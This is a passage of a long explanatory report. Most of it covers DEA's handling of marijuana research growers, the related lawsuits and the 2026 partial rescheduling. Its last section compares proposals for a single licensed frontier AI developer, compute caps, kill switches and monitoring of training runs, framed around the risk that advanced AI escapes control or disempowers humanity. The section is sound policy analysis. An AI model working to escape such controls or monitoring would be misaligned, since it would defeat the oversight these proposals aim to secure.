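The government's use of the opinion supports Mikos more than the opinion itself does. Under OLC's reasoning, the Mississippi arrangement was also unlawful, yet it continued under its contract while new applicants waited. The opinion also described several workable solutions. DEA could buy the crop before it was grown, supervise growers closely enough to make them its agents, or station an employee at the National Center after the harvest. Whitaker saw no need for new legislation and identified an existing DEA fund that could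 pay for the marijuana. The opinion did not prevent DEA from registering more growers, but the agency took more than 21 months to propose rules to implement the opinion.

### The suit to force a decision

In June 2019 Sisley's company, Scottsdale, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring an official to carry out a legal duty. DEA had not ruled on Sisley's application, so she had no decision to appeal.

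The duty came from a 2015 amendment to the CSA. If someone applies to make a controlled drug "for use only in a clinical trial", DEA must publish a notice within 90 days of accepting the application for filing. After the comment period ends, DEA has another 90 days to register the applicant or serve an order to show cause, unless it has granted a hearing under another provision. Scottsdale argued that the deadline for the notice on its application had passed more than two years earlier.

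A missed deadline does not automatically entitle an applicant to the writ. Under a test from a 1984 case about the Federal Communications Commission, the court asks whether the agency has taken a reasonable time, considering any timetable Congress set. The court tolerates delay less when it affects health than when it affects only money. It also considers the harm done by waiting and whether an order would disrupt more important work. The applicant need not prove that the agency acted improperly. Scottsdale said DEA had no good reason to delay a two-page notice and that veterans were suffering in the meantime.

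The court ordered DEA to respond. On August 26 DEA (2019) announced that it was moving forward to expand marijuana research. The next day it published a notice covering all 33 applications, and on August 28 it told the court that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

However, DEA said in the notice that it would write new rules before deciding any application. It said that the number of applicants was unprecedented and that a continuing Justice Department review had found that its policies might need to change. DEA did not mention that OLC had answered the treaty question fourteen months earlier.

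In Scottsdale Research Institute's *Reply in Support of Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2019), the company's lawyers argued that DEA's notice was not the one they had asked for. It listed the wrong drug, marijuana extract, and a filing date almost two months too late. It also did not cite the clinical trial provision, so they feared it would not start the 90 days for a decision. They added that DEA had a backlog of 33 applications only because it had decided none in three years. Their point about the backlog is convincing, since most of the applications had arrived well before OLC finished its opinion.

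The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in September 2018 that OLC believed the growers program violated the treaty. In a footnote, the lawyers suggested that DEA was avoiding final decisions to keep an undisclosed opinion away from the courts. The opinion did exist, but the later record does not prove that DEA was trying to hide it from judges.

DEA published a corrected notice on October 11, 2019. A week later, three D.C. Circuit judges denied the petition in *In re Scottsdale Research Institute* (2019). Scottsdale's request for a notice was moot because DEA had now published one. The judges also refused to keep the case open to enforce the deadline for a decision, because the company had not shown bad faith or a history of chronic delay in which DEA repeatedly missed its own projections. DEA had given the applicants no projected date for a decision. The judges allowed Scottsdale to return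 to court if there was "significant delay".

### What a court can do about delay

Until DEA acted on the applications, its delay kept new growers out as effectively as refusals would have, and left researchers who needed a new farm no better off. Delay was also easier for DEA. To refuse the applications, the agency would have had to give reasons, offer hearings and defend the results in court, as it had with Craker. While it waited, it did not have to prove that supply was adequate or that the treaty prevented new registrations. The delay does not show that DEA meant to refuse every applicant, and it later registered some of them.

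Judges have limited ways to deal with this. They can order an agency to take a step that the law requires, or keep a case open and demand progress reports, as the D.C. Circuit did in the 1984 case. Scottsdale accepted that a writ would still have left DEA free to refuse its application. An agency can also end such a case by taking the overdue step before the judges rule. DEA did so in 2013, when the drug company Eisai sued over a fourteen-month wait for DEA to schedule its epilepsy medicine. DEA told the court that it had sent the rule for publication, and the court denied the petition the following week.

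Lawsuits still got more out of DEA than letters did. Sisley and members of Congress had obtained nothing in three years, and DEA published its notice only after the court ordered it to respond. The 90-day deadline helped by giving Scottsdale a specific duty to enforce, but Congress had attached no consequence to missing it.

A stronger law might let an applicant proceed if the agency fails to act, as the 2025 Act does for registered researchers after 30 days. This would be much riskier for new manufacturers, which could start producing a dangerous drug before anyone had checked their security. Congress could instead require the agency to approve an application or refuse it with reasons by a fixed date, so that a refused applicant could appeal.

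### The records suit and the 2020 rule

DEA published its proposed rules on March 23, 2020. Under them, the agency would carry out all five of the treaty's tasks itself, which meant buying each grower's crop and taking possession of it. DEA said the Justice Department had told it to change its practices, but did not publish the department's advice.

Scottsdale sued again, this time under the part of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish certain records without waiting for a request. The government settled, and the Justice Department posted the OLC opinion online on April 29, 2020, nearly 23 months after Whitaker signed it. That left the public 23 days to read the opinion and comment on the proposed rule, according to the First Circuit's *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2022).

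DEA issued the final rule on December 18, 2020, with one minor change. It had rejected requests to exempt research growers from registration and to let scientists buy from state-licensed dispensaries. The agency said one purpose of the rule was to increase the number and variety of growers. DEA (2021) announced in May 2021 that it had sent agreements to several applicants as the next step towards approval. Scottsdale received its registration that fall, about five years after Sisley had applied.

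### The First Circuit upholds the rule

Craker and Scottsdale challenged the rule in the First Circuit, which rejected every claim on August 9, 2022. Judge William Kayatta wrote the opinion.

The challengers argued that the public could not comment properly on the proposal because DEA had withheld the legal opinion behind it. Federal law requires an agency to refer to its legal authority when it proposes a rule, and Kayatta held that DEA had done this by citing its powers under the CSA. DEA had also summarized the treaty problem. In any case, he wrote, the omission had done no harm, because the opinion came out before comments closed, as a result of Scottsdale's records suit, and the challengers could not say what they would have added with more time.

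The challengers also argued that DEA had adopted OLC's view instead of doing its own reasoning. The court saw nothing wrong with an agency relying on OLC, whose job is to give such advice, and found no sign that DEA disagreed with OLC's view. The judges did not decide whether OLC was right about physical possession, because the case was about how DEA had made the rule and about its powers under the CSA.

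The challengers also objected to how the rule treats the public interest factors. Under the rule, DEA gives particular emphasis to whether an applicant has obeyed federal drug law. The challengers pointed out that the statute mentions only the applicant's convictions and compliance with state and local law, and argued that DEA was adding factors of its own. Kayatta answered that Congress had told DEA to consider "such other factors" as may be relevant to public health and safety, and that a record of breaking drug laws is relevant. He said the court would have reached this conclusion without deferring to DEA, so the end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 does little to weaken it.

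They also objected that DEA had turned the limit on the number of manufacturers into a fixed cap. The court found no cap, because DEA had copied the statute's wording into the rule and its explanation matched Leonhart's view that the limit was something to consider.

The dispute over the term "medicinal cannabis" was closer. The treaty lets a government give up its wholesale monopoly over such products, and DEA had limited the term to drugs that companies may legally market under federal food and drug law. Kayatta acknowledged some support in the treaty for a broader meaning. But he reasoned that the treaty permits a government to give up control and does not require it to, so DEA could keep more control than the treaty requires.

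Only Craker argued that it was unfair to apply the new rule to people who had applied under the 2016 policy. He had prepared his second application to meet the old terms, and DEA now considered it incomplete because he had not filed a new form. The judges held that filing an application does not entitle the applicant to the rules in force at the time. They added that asking for another form does not amount to refusing the application, at least without evidence that it does.

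The general principle is sensible, because an agency could hardly improve its rules if it had to apply the old ones to every pending application. But in this case the rules changed while DEA was delaying the applications. If DEA had decided them within its usual four to six months, most applicants would have had an answer before OLC signed its opinion. Craker was still waiting for a decision when the court ruled against him.

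## New growers and the partial rescheduling of 2026

The 2020 rule ended the University of Mississippi's monopoly and made DEA the buyer of every research crop. Five years after the first new growers registered, the Justice Department opened a second, much wider route to registration, for businesses that had been selling medical marijuana under state law.

### A sale under the 2020 rule

A grower needs a customer before it can plant. Suppose a registered farm wants to supply five kilograms to a university researcher from its 2027 crop. DEA describes the steps on its web page for growers:

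1. The farm and the researcher sign a "bona fide supply agreement", which states the price and the researcher's DEA registration number.
2. By May 1, 2026, the farm applies for a quota for the following year and attaches the agreement. DEA counts only agreements with buyers who already have a registration.
3. Once DEA grants the quota, the farm may plant.
4. Fifteen days before the harvest, the farm tells DEA when it will begin and sends an invoice for the crop. The researcher sends DEA an order form, and DEA bills her for the price plus an administrative fee.
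5. DEA staff come to the farm to take possession, on the day of the harvest if they can and within four months at the latest. They may leave the marijuana in a secure store on the farm, but DEA now owns it.
6. When the researcher has paid, DEA authorizes the farm to ship the marijuana to her at the farm's expense. DEA pays the farm within 30 days of taking ownership.

This procedure answers OLC's 2018 objection that no federal agency bought the crop or took possession of it. In practice, the marijuana may go from the field to the farm's own vault and then to the researcher, with DEA owning it briefly in between. The more important change for scientists is that the farm and the researcher choose each other and negotiate the price. NIDA used to decide which marijuana to order and who received it.

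The grower carries most of the risk. If the researcher hasn't paid by the time DEA is ready to take ownership, DEA refuses that part of the crop. If no payment arrives within four months of the harvest and the grower cannot find another buyer, DEA orders the grower to destroy the marijuana. A researcher who receives a defective batch can seek compensation only from the grower.

The timetable also makes it hard to respond to new demand. A scientist who wins a grant in June 2026 has missed the regular deadline for the 2027 crop. She may be able to buy from a grower's existing stock, which requires only that DEA receive 15 days' notice and not object, but a grower with few customers has little reason to store many varieties.

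### The fee and the registered growers

DEA sets the administrative fee by dividing the program's estimated cost by the national production quota. For 2024, it divided $784,594 by 6,675 kilograms and rounded the result, $117.54, to $118 per kilogram, or about 12 cents a gram. Fees on the roughly 6 kilograms needed for the veterans' trial would have been about $700, on top of the growers' prices.

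Because the formula uses the quota, DEA recovers its full cost only if growers sell everything they are allowed to grow. If they sold a tenth of it, the fees would bring in about $78,000. DEA does not report sales or harvests on the page, so the quota shows how much the agency allowed, not how much researchers bought.

In December 2025 the page still gave the 2024 fee. It listed eight growers: Biopharmaceutical Research Company, Bright Green, Groff NA Hemplex, Irvine Labs, Maridose, Royal Emerald, the Scottsdale Research Institute and the National Center in Mississippi. Earlier that year there had been reports of at least ten growers besides the Mississippi center. Some growers may have let their registrations lapse, or DEA may not have kept the list current.

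### MMJ BioPharma Cultivation's application

MMJ BioPharma Cultivation applied to become a bulk manufacturer in December 2018, two years before DEA issued the rule. Its parent company wants to make capsules from marijuana extract to treat Huntington's disease and multiple sclerosis. The parent has two investigational new drug applications with the FDA and a DEA registration for an analytical laboratory, and it has spent more than $10 million, according to MMJ International Holdings' press release *Marijuana Rescheduling* (November 25, 2026). The release does not mention a registration to grow marijuana.

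MMJ and DEA disputed whether the company had a genuine supply agreement. Requiring one suits a farm that sells to outside researchers better than a company that plans to make a drug from its own crop. DEA allows a grower to be its own buyer at a nominal price, but counts the agreement only if the buying side of the business is already registered.

MMJ also challenged DEA's in-house administrative law judges in federal court. It argued that their strong protection against dismissal is unconstitutional because the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a similar double layer of protection for members of an accounting oversight board, but its ruling did not cover administrative law judges. Even if MMJ won, the usual remedy would be a new hearing before a different official, and DEA could still refuse the application.

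### Research marijuana and the state markets

While DEA was registering its few research growers, doctors and dispensaries were supplying millions of patients under state law. High Times' *Marijuana Rescheduling* cites government figures of more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend marijuana to more than six million patients in 43 states and other jurisdictions. If DEA had shared the whole 6,675-kilogram quota among those patients, each would have received about 1.1 grams for the year, less than the 1.8 grams that volunteers in the veterans' trial could smoke in a day.

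These figures exclude recreational use. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia have removed some criminal penalties for recreational marijuana use by adults, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress helped the medical markets grow. In every budget since fiscal year 2015, it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. Courts have read this as a ban on federal prosecutions of people who follow those laws, so compliant dispensaries had little reason to fear a federal charge. Selling marijuana remained a federal crime, however, and the tax code still denied sellers ordinary business deductions.

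Scientists had no such protection in practice, because they depended on DEA registrations and often on federal grants, and could lose both by buying cannabis from a local dispensary. The federal ban therefore restricted research much more effectively than it restricted medical use.

### The 2024 opinion on accepted medical use

A drug cannot leave Schedule I by the ordinary route unless it has a "currently accepted medical use". The Controlled Substances Act does not define the phrase, and the argument over its meaning goes back to a 1972 petition to reschedule marijuana. *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana*, a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion dated April 11, 2024, recounts the history. By 1980 the D.C. Circuit had sent DEA's refusals back three times. In 1989 DEA refused again, using an eight-part test that required, among other things, that the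 drug be generally available. In 1991 the court said that a Schedule I drug could not logically meet three of the eight parts.

DEA replaced that test in 1992 with five requirements: the drug's chemistry must be known and reproducible, there must be adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies must prove that it works, qualified experts must accept it, and the scientific evidence must be widely available. The D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1994, and DEA used them to refuse petitions for the next two decades.

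In 2023 HHS proposed an easier two-part test. Licensed health care providers must have widespread experience with medical use of the drug under state programs, and there must be "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses. HHS concluded that marijuana passed and recommended moving it to Schedule III.

OLC answered three questions about that recommendation:

- It found DEA's five-part test "impermissibly narrow" and held that a drug which passes the HHS test has an accepted medical use, even without FDA approval.
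- DEA does not have to accept HHS's overall conclusion on medical use. The scientific findings behind the conclusion bind DEA until formal rulemaking begins. After that, DEA must still give them significant deference and may not redo the assessment from scratch.
- The Single Convention does not require the United States to keep marijuana in Schedule I or II. DEA can put it in Schedule III and fill the modest gaps in control with extra regulations.

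The change of test mattered because DEA had taken its five requirements from the standards for FDA approval. A drug could meet them only through large, controlled studies, which Schedule I made hard to run. Evidence from ordinary medical practice also counts under the HHS test.

Most of that practice had broken federal law. If the states had obeyed the ban, doctors would not have had the widespread experience that HHS counted, and marijuana would have failed the first part of the test. The new standard helps a drug like psilocybin much less because its state programs are far smaller.

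### What the April 2026 order changed

President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to speed up its work on medical marijuana, and Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the resulting order on April 22, 2026. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the order as published on April 28, moved two groups of products from Schedule I to Schedule III: FDA-approved drugs that contain marijuana, and marijuana that a business handles under a state medical licence. The first group covered future products, because the FDA had not approved marijuana itself and the order did not reschedule existing cannabis-based medicines.

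All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including recreational marijuana in states that allow it. Identical plants can therefore be in different schedules, depending on the legal channel through which people grow and sell them, as a law firm's note on Mondaq explains.

Blanche issued the order under the treaty power, which let him skip the usual findings and procedure. But a 1977 D.C. Circuit decision had held that DEA must still ask for HHS's scientific evaluation when the treaty leaves a choice between schedules. Blanche answered in a footnote that HHS had supplied one in 2023.

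Whether the treaty power fits this case is less clear. It applies when a treaty requires control of a drug, but marijuana was already under the strictest American controls, and Blanche wrote that several schedules would satisfy the Single Convention. He cited a 1972 OLC opinion that the power covers more than drugs newly added to a treaty, and DEA's use of it in 2018 to put certain cannabis-derived medicines in Schedule V. Those precedents support him, but neither involved an industry of this size.

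In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order while it considers challenges from a drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company. The judges said the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The ruling did not decide whether Blanche had used the power lawfully.

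### Registration for state-licensed businesses

The order lets state-licensed medical businesses register with DEA as manufacturers, distributors or dispensers. DEA must accept the state licence as proof that state law allows the work, and must register the business unless registration would be against the public interest or the treaty. The public interest test is the one for Schedules III to V, so an applicant does not have to show that the country needs another grower, which is the question on which Craker lost.

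The order also relies on the states for most day-to-day controls. A registered business may follow state rules on security, packaging and disposal, and DEA must accept state records as far as it can. Patients need only the certificate that their state requires, not a federal prescription. If the state suspends a licence, the federal registration is suspended automatically.

Blanche justified this by finding that state programs had built "robust infrastructure for preventing diversion". He also had a practical reason, since DEA could hardly inspect thousands of farms and shops quickly enough to approve each one under its usual rules. Businesses that applied by June 26, 2026, could keep operating under their state licences while they waited.

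About 2,100 manufacturers, 700 distributors and 4,300 dispensers applied in time, according to Justice Department figures in MMJ International Holdings' *DOJ Tells Federal Appeals Court That State Marijuana Operators Violated Federal Law* (2026). One company can apply in several categories, and "manufacturers" includes firms that process marijuana without growing it. Even so, manufacturers that applied outnumbered the research growers on DEA's list by more than 250 to 1.

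### Buying and reselling the state crops

DEA's staff could not collect every state-licensed crop, so the order replaces the research growers' procedure with a simpler one. Each state-licensed grower sets a nominal price. DEA buys the crop at that price and sells it straight back, adding only the administrative fee. The grower must keep the marijuana somewhere DEA can access until both sales are complete.

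This is hard to reconcile with OLC's 2018 opinion, which the order cites. In it, Whitaker concluded that the agency must take physical possession of the crop and that a power to control it from a distance was not enough. A right of access to the grower's own warehouse looks much closer to control from a distance.

The order also says that state-licensed marijuana is exempt from the government's wholesale monopoly because the treaty makes an exception for "medicinal cannabis". But the order repeats DEA's narrow definition of that term, which excludes state-licensed marijuana because the FDA has not approved it. The purchase and resale might satisfy a lenient reading of the treaty, but the government had rejected lenient readings when it made research growers wait for the 2020 rule.

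### What researchers gained

Under the order, a registered marijuana researcher may buy from a state-licensed business without breaking the CSA, and DEA may not hold the purchase against her registration. She could now study the products that patients use, including the strong varieties and extracts that NIDA lacked.

The seller must hold a valid federal registration at the time of the sale. The order lets businesses that applied on time keep operating while DEA reviews them, but its protection for researchers does not mention sellers with pending applications. A cautious university might therefore wait until its supplier is registered.

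Researchers still need their own registrations. The 2022 marijuana research law applies to marijuana whatever its schedule, so rescheduling may simplify research less than the change suggests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scientists' new freedom is mainly in where they get the drug.

### The dispute over trading partners

On October 30, 2026, DEA published guidance on how the new system would work while applications were pending. Businesses that had applied on time could trade only with each other and with registrants. DEA expected them to check their trading partners and rearrange their supplies by November 29. A business that traded with an ineligible firm risked losing its registration or its chance of getting one.

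Three companies asked the D.C. Circuit to block the guidance, according to the National Law Review's *Back to the Deadline* (2026). Standard Wellness Utah expected to lose about $275,900 in monthly sales, and NW Confections, in Oklahoma, said it would become insolvent. State laws generally prevent medical businesses from trading across state lines, so a company that lost a local supplier usually could not replace it with one in another state. The companies argued that the guidance contradicted the April order and that DEA had imposed new rules without asking for comments. Their figures are predictions by interested parties, but it is easy to see how dividing a small state market in two could hurt companies that cannot trade outside it.

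The Justice Department replied on November 23 that the companies had "no reliance interests in violating federal law". It said the CSA is meant to create a closed system in which only registrants handle a drug until it reaches the patient. MMJ, which opposes the April order, said this contradicted Blanche's praise for the state programs. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a state can guard its marijuana well while allowing sales that federal law forbids. But the government had told these businesses in April that they could carry on, and the closed system it insisted on seven months later would have cut some of them off from their suppliers.

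DEA still has a serious case for the restriction. If a registered dispensary may buy from an unregistered farm, DEA cannot account for the marijuana from harvest to sale, and that accounting is the main protection registration provides. A longer transition would have served the same aim with less disruption.

The D.C. Circuit paused the restriction on November 25 to give itself time to consider the companies' requests (Angell, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*, 2026). The three judges said their order was not a ruling on the merits, according to MMJ International Holdings' *No DEA Marijuana Registration Number, No Lawful Drug Supply* (2026).

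According to Gilmore's *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know* (2026), the pause did not stop DEA from serving orders to show cause. In late October, DEA took several steps against businesses that hold both medical and recreational licences, and Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) warns that they could be refused registration. Many of these firms sell the same kind of marijuana to patients and recreational customers, but the order puts it in two different schedules.

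### The hearing on the remaining marijuana

A separate proceeding will decide whether all marijuana moves to Schedule III. The Justice Department proposed this in 2024, and DEA restarted the stalled hearing on June 29, 2026, before Administrative Law Judge Derek Julius. The hearing lasted 11 days, into mid-July.

DEA chose who could take part and admitted no outside supporter of the proposal. DEA (2026) named the anti-legalization group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, a drug-testing trade association, a group for victims of drugged driving, a doctor, a pharmacist and four states. All of them opposed the proposal. Louisiana later withdrew.

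This left DEA to argue alone against the Schedule I status it had defended for decades. In *The Quietest Fight Of DEA's Life* (Mondaq, 2026), a lawyer complained that DEA raised few objections and did not cross-examine most of the opposing witnesses. The government may have thought it needed little more than the HHS evaluation, but it was much more combative in its closing brief in August, where it attacked several opposing experts and quoted others in support of medical use.

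The government relied on HHS's finding of credible support for marijuana in treating chronic pain, nausea from chemotherapy, and loss of appetite related to a medical condition. One accepted use is enough to take a drug out of Schedule I. HHS had also found that 30 percent of people who used marijuana nonmedically did so on at least 20 days a month. But the drug ranked near the bottom for overdose deaths, hospital visits and serious addiction, below heroin, oxycodone and cocaine. These figures already reflected the very strong products in state markets.

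HHS acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. The drugs have different groups of users, and the ranking of harms did not always match the drugs' schedules. The data still make it hard to argue that marijuana is as dangerous as heroin, but they are less useful for choosing between Schedules II and III.

The objectors focused on the two-part test, which HHS had first used for marijuana. They said it was far less rigorous than the old test because it dropped requirements such as reproducible chemistry, according to the National Law Review's *Inside the DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*. The government answered that OLC had already settled the question and that its opinion bound the judge.

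Some of the objectors' best evidence came from federal scientists. Dominic Chiapperino, the FDA official who supervised the HHS evaluation, called marijuana a "variable substance" that would not have passed the first part of DEA's old test. Luli Akinfiresoye, a DEA pharmacologist, testified that it failed all five parts. MMJ International Holdings' *The Games DEA Attorneys Play* (2026) collects this testimony from the opposing briefs. It adds that the HHS office that counted the practitioners sent no witness, and that Chiapperino could not explain how the office had interpreted their experience.

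The testimony about the old test matters only if that test still applies, but the missing witness is a problem under either test. The figures of six million patients and 30,000 practitioners show that medical use is common, but not how many doctors treat each condition or how well the patients do. HHS therefore depends on the second part of its test for evidence that the drug works, and that part requires only "some" credible support.

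An OLC opinion can bind the agencies but not the courts. If the case reaches judges, they will have to decide what "currently accepted medical use" means without deferring to either DEA or HHS. The D.C. Circuit's 1994 decision gives the objectors some help, but it held only that the five-part test was a reasonable reading. "Accepted" could mean accepted by doctors, as HHS says, or accepted on the basis of scientific proof, as DEA said for thirty years.

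After the hearing, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported gaps in how DEA and the FDA divide their work on scheduling. The objectors asked Julius to reopen the hearing. He refused in October but allowed more briefs (NORML 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). In the last round of briefs, DEA said the report did not undermine its proposal, while the objectors said the flaws in the process had done irreparable damage (Angell 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

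Julius was still considering his recommendation in mid-November 2026. DEA Administrator Terry Cole may accept it, reject it or choose another schedule, and the losing side can then go to court. Schedule II is a possible compromise, but it would keep the production quotas, the tax penalty and the limit on the number of manufacturers. Schedule III would end the tax penalty and the limit on manufacturers, though growers would still need quotas under the treaty. Recreational sales would remain a federal crime under either schedule.

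## Proposals to license a single frontier AI developer

Some AI researchers and campaigners want the law to allow at most one developer to train frontier AI, much as American marijuana researchers had only one lawful supplier for about half a century. They fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that such systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A company that stops alone only lets its competitors overtake it, so they want governments to stop everyone at once. They disagree about whether anyone should then be licensed to continue.

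### One facility and a ban on everyone else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international body, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, while MAGIC's scientists continued development in one secure facility.

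Many other proposals rely on testing finished systems. Hausenloy and colleagues think this comes too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities while it is still in training. In a central facility, supervisors could watch each run and stop it at the first sign of danger.

To enforce the ban, member states would first order cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers, to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems too optimistic for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centers and would have to monitor itself. In the longer term, members would also track AI chips and restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.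 Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal.

MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as the largest of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and try to make them easier to understand and limit. Its scientists could move on to more capable systems only after proving these safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The facility would need security like that of a nuclear weapons program, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would have to pass background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left.

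In return for giving up their own projects, member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as new medicines, from specialized systems. MAGIC could give these to every member at little or no extra cost. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would also share their economic gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that some of these aims conflict. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because many research groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than a single closed institution, but a network would be harder to guard. They also want as many countries as possible to join the ban but only a few people to see the most advanced research. Even scientists from member states would have to wait to see MAGIC's results until it had vetted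 them, because a method that gets more ability out of a small model might make a large one dangerous.

The proposal expressly does not address whether governments would agree to it or the "specific legislative strategies and rules needed to enforce a ban". Its main text also gives no figure for the limit on computing power, no voting rules for member states and no penalty for an illegal training run. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could first pass national bans, which would later form the basis of a treaty.

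### A cap on training compute

Miotti (2025) proposed banning everyone except MAGIC from training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. He described this limit as around the size of ChatGPT. The proposal appears in *Taking control*, a paper he first wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

He would also set a lower limit, for which he gives no figure. To train a model between the two limits, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Training runs below the lower limit would need no permission.

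Miotti compares this middle tier to nuclear licensing, in which the operator must show that a reactor is safe. But he concedes that AI experts do not know how to show this for a powerful model, so a strict regulator might approve nothing in the middle tier for years.

Miotti would also have MAGIC set the threshold for the ban, from which MAGIC alone would be exempt. MAGIC would update the threshold because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation. It would also develop a "kill switch", a system of alarms and contacts that would let governments quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

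### A ban with no standing exemption

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that names no exempt developer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto its decisions. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than that. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

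A developer would need permission for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission.

Article IV of the draft lets the technical body authorize "specific carveouts" above the main limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. The first three categories are narrow, but "other activities" could in principle include something like MAGIC if neither country objected.

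| Proposal | Main limit | Who could train above it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No figure | MAGIC only | Member states, by treaty |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | MAGIC only | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

To enforce their limits, Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so somebody with a small hidden cluster could cross the lower limit far more easily.

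*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed caps, ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). By MIRI's estimate, 16 chips would pass the lowest cap in less than a day but need about 20 years to reach the highest. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would therefore require a licence for work that a small university laboratory could do.

### Would one developer be safer than several?

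Scher and colleagues prefer a complete halt over a joint global project. They argue that nobody, whether a company, a regulator or an international body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values. If the danger comes from the system itself, having a treaty organization build it instead of a company does not remove the danger.

MAGIC's supporters can reply that much of the danger comes from haste. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", the speed or ability that a developer gives up by being careful. A careful company may lose customers to a less careful one, but MAGIC would have no lawful competitors and could take its time. It would also have to stop if it could not prove its systems safe.

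This is a good answer to the worry about haste, but it does not supply the missing knowledge. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer kinds of system MAGIC would try to build. If MAGIC followed its rule strictly, it would probably build nothing more capable than existing models for a long time, which would be close to MIRI's halt with a central laboratory added. If it relaxed the rule, it would run much the same risk as the companies.

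The plan's safety therefore depends on who could tell MAGIC to stop. Miotti leaves the decision to MAGIC's own researchers and to world leaders, who would also be waiting for the benefits. The MIRI draft separates the developer from the people who approve its work and gives the decision to inspectors from two rival powers. A treaty could put MAGIC under the same kind of inspection, which would answer part of the objection.

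MAGIC's supporters could also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, or even to help with the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and researchers would have to control either kind before they could trust its help. But one of their possible conditions for lifting the ban is a cautious, globally monitored development project. They would first want a record of solved safety problems over several years, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would open the facility at the start.

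### Who would control the consortium?

If MAGIC succeeded, a single organization would hold the world's most powerful technology. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that a treaty would give many countries a say, including poorer ones that now have little influence over AI companies. But they would let only a small, carefully selected group see the advanced research, so most members would have to trust reports about work they could not inspect.

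*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might hesitate, focusing on mid-sized economies that rely on American or Chinese AI. A foreign supplier could copy their data, cut off their service or keep its best models for itself. MAGIC's members would face a similar risk unless the treaty gave them enforceable rights to its results. The 2023 proposal promises fair shares but does not specify who could enforce them.

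Scher and colleagues address the danger of concentrated power when defending their own plan, which also requires governments to monitor data centers and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong argument for a ban but a weaker one for exempting a developer, because a small group might eventually have the system under MAGIC, whereas nobody would under a halt.

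Political favoritism is another worry. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that must approve AI models would probably punish companies it dislikes. Its criticism is of FDA-style approval of new models, under which many companies could still compete. Under a single licence, the initial choice of who runs the laboratory would matter even more, because the losers would have no other lawful way to do the work.

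### Would rivals join?

A ban helps little if developers elsewhere keep training frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

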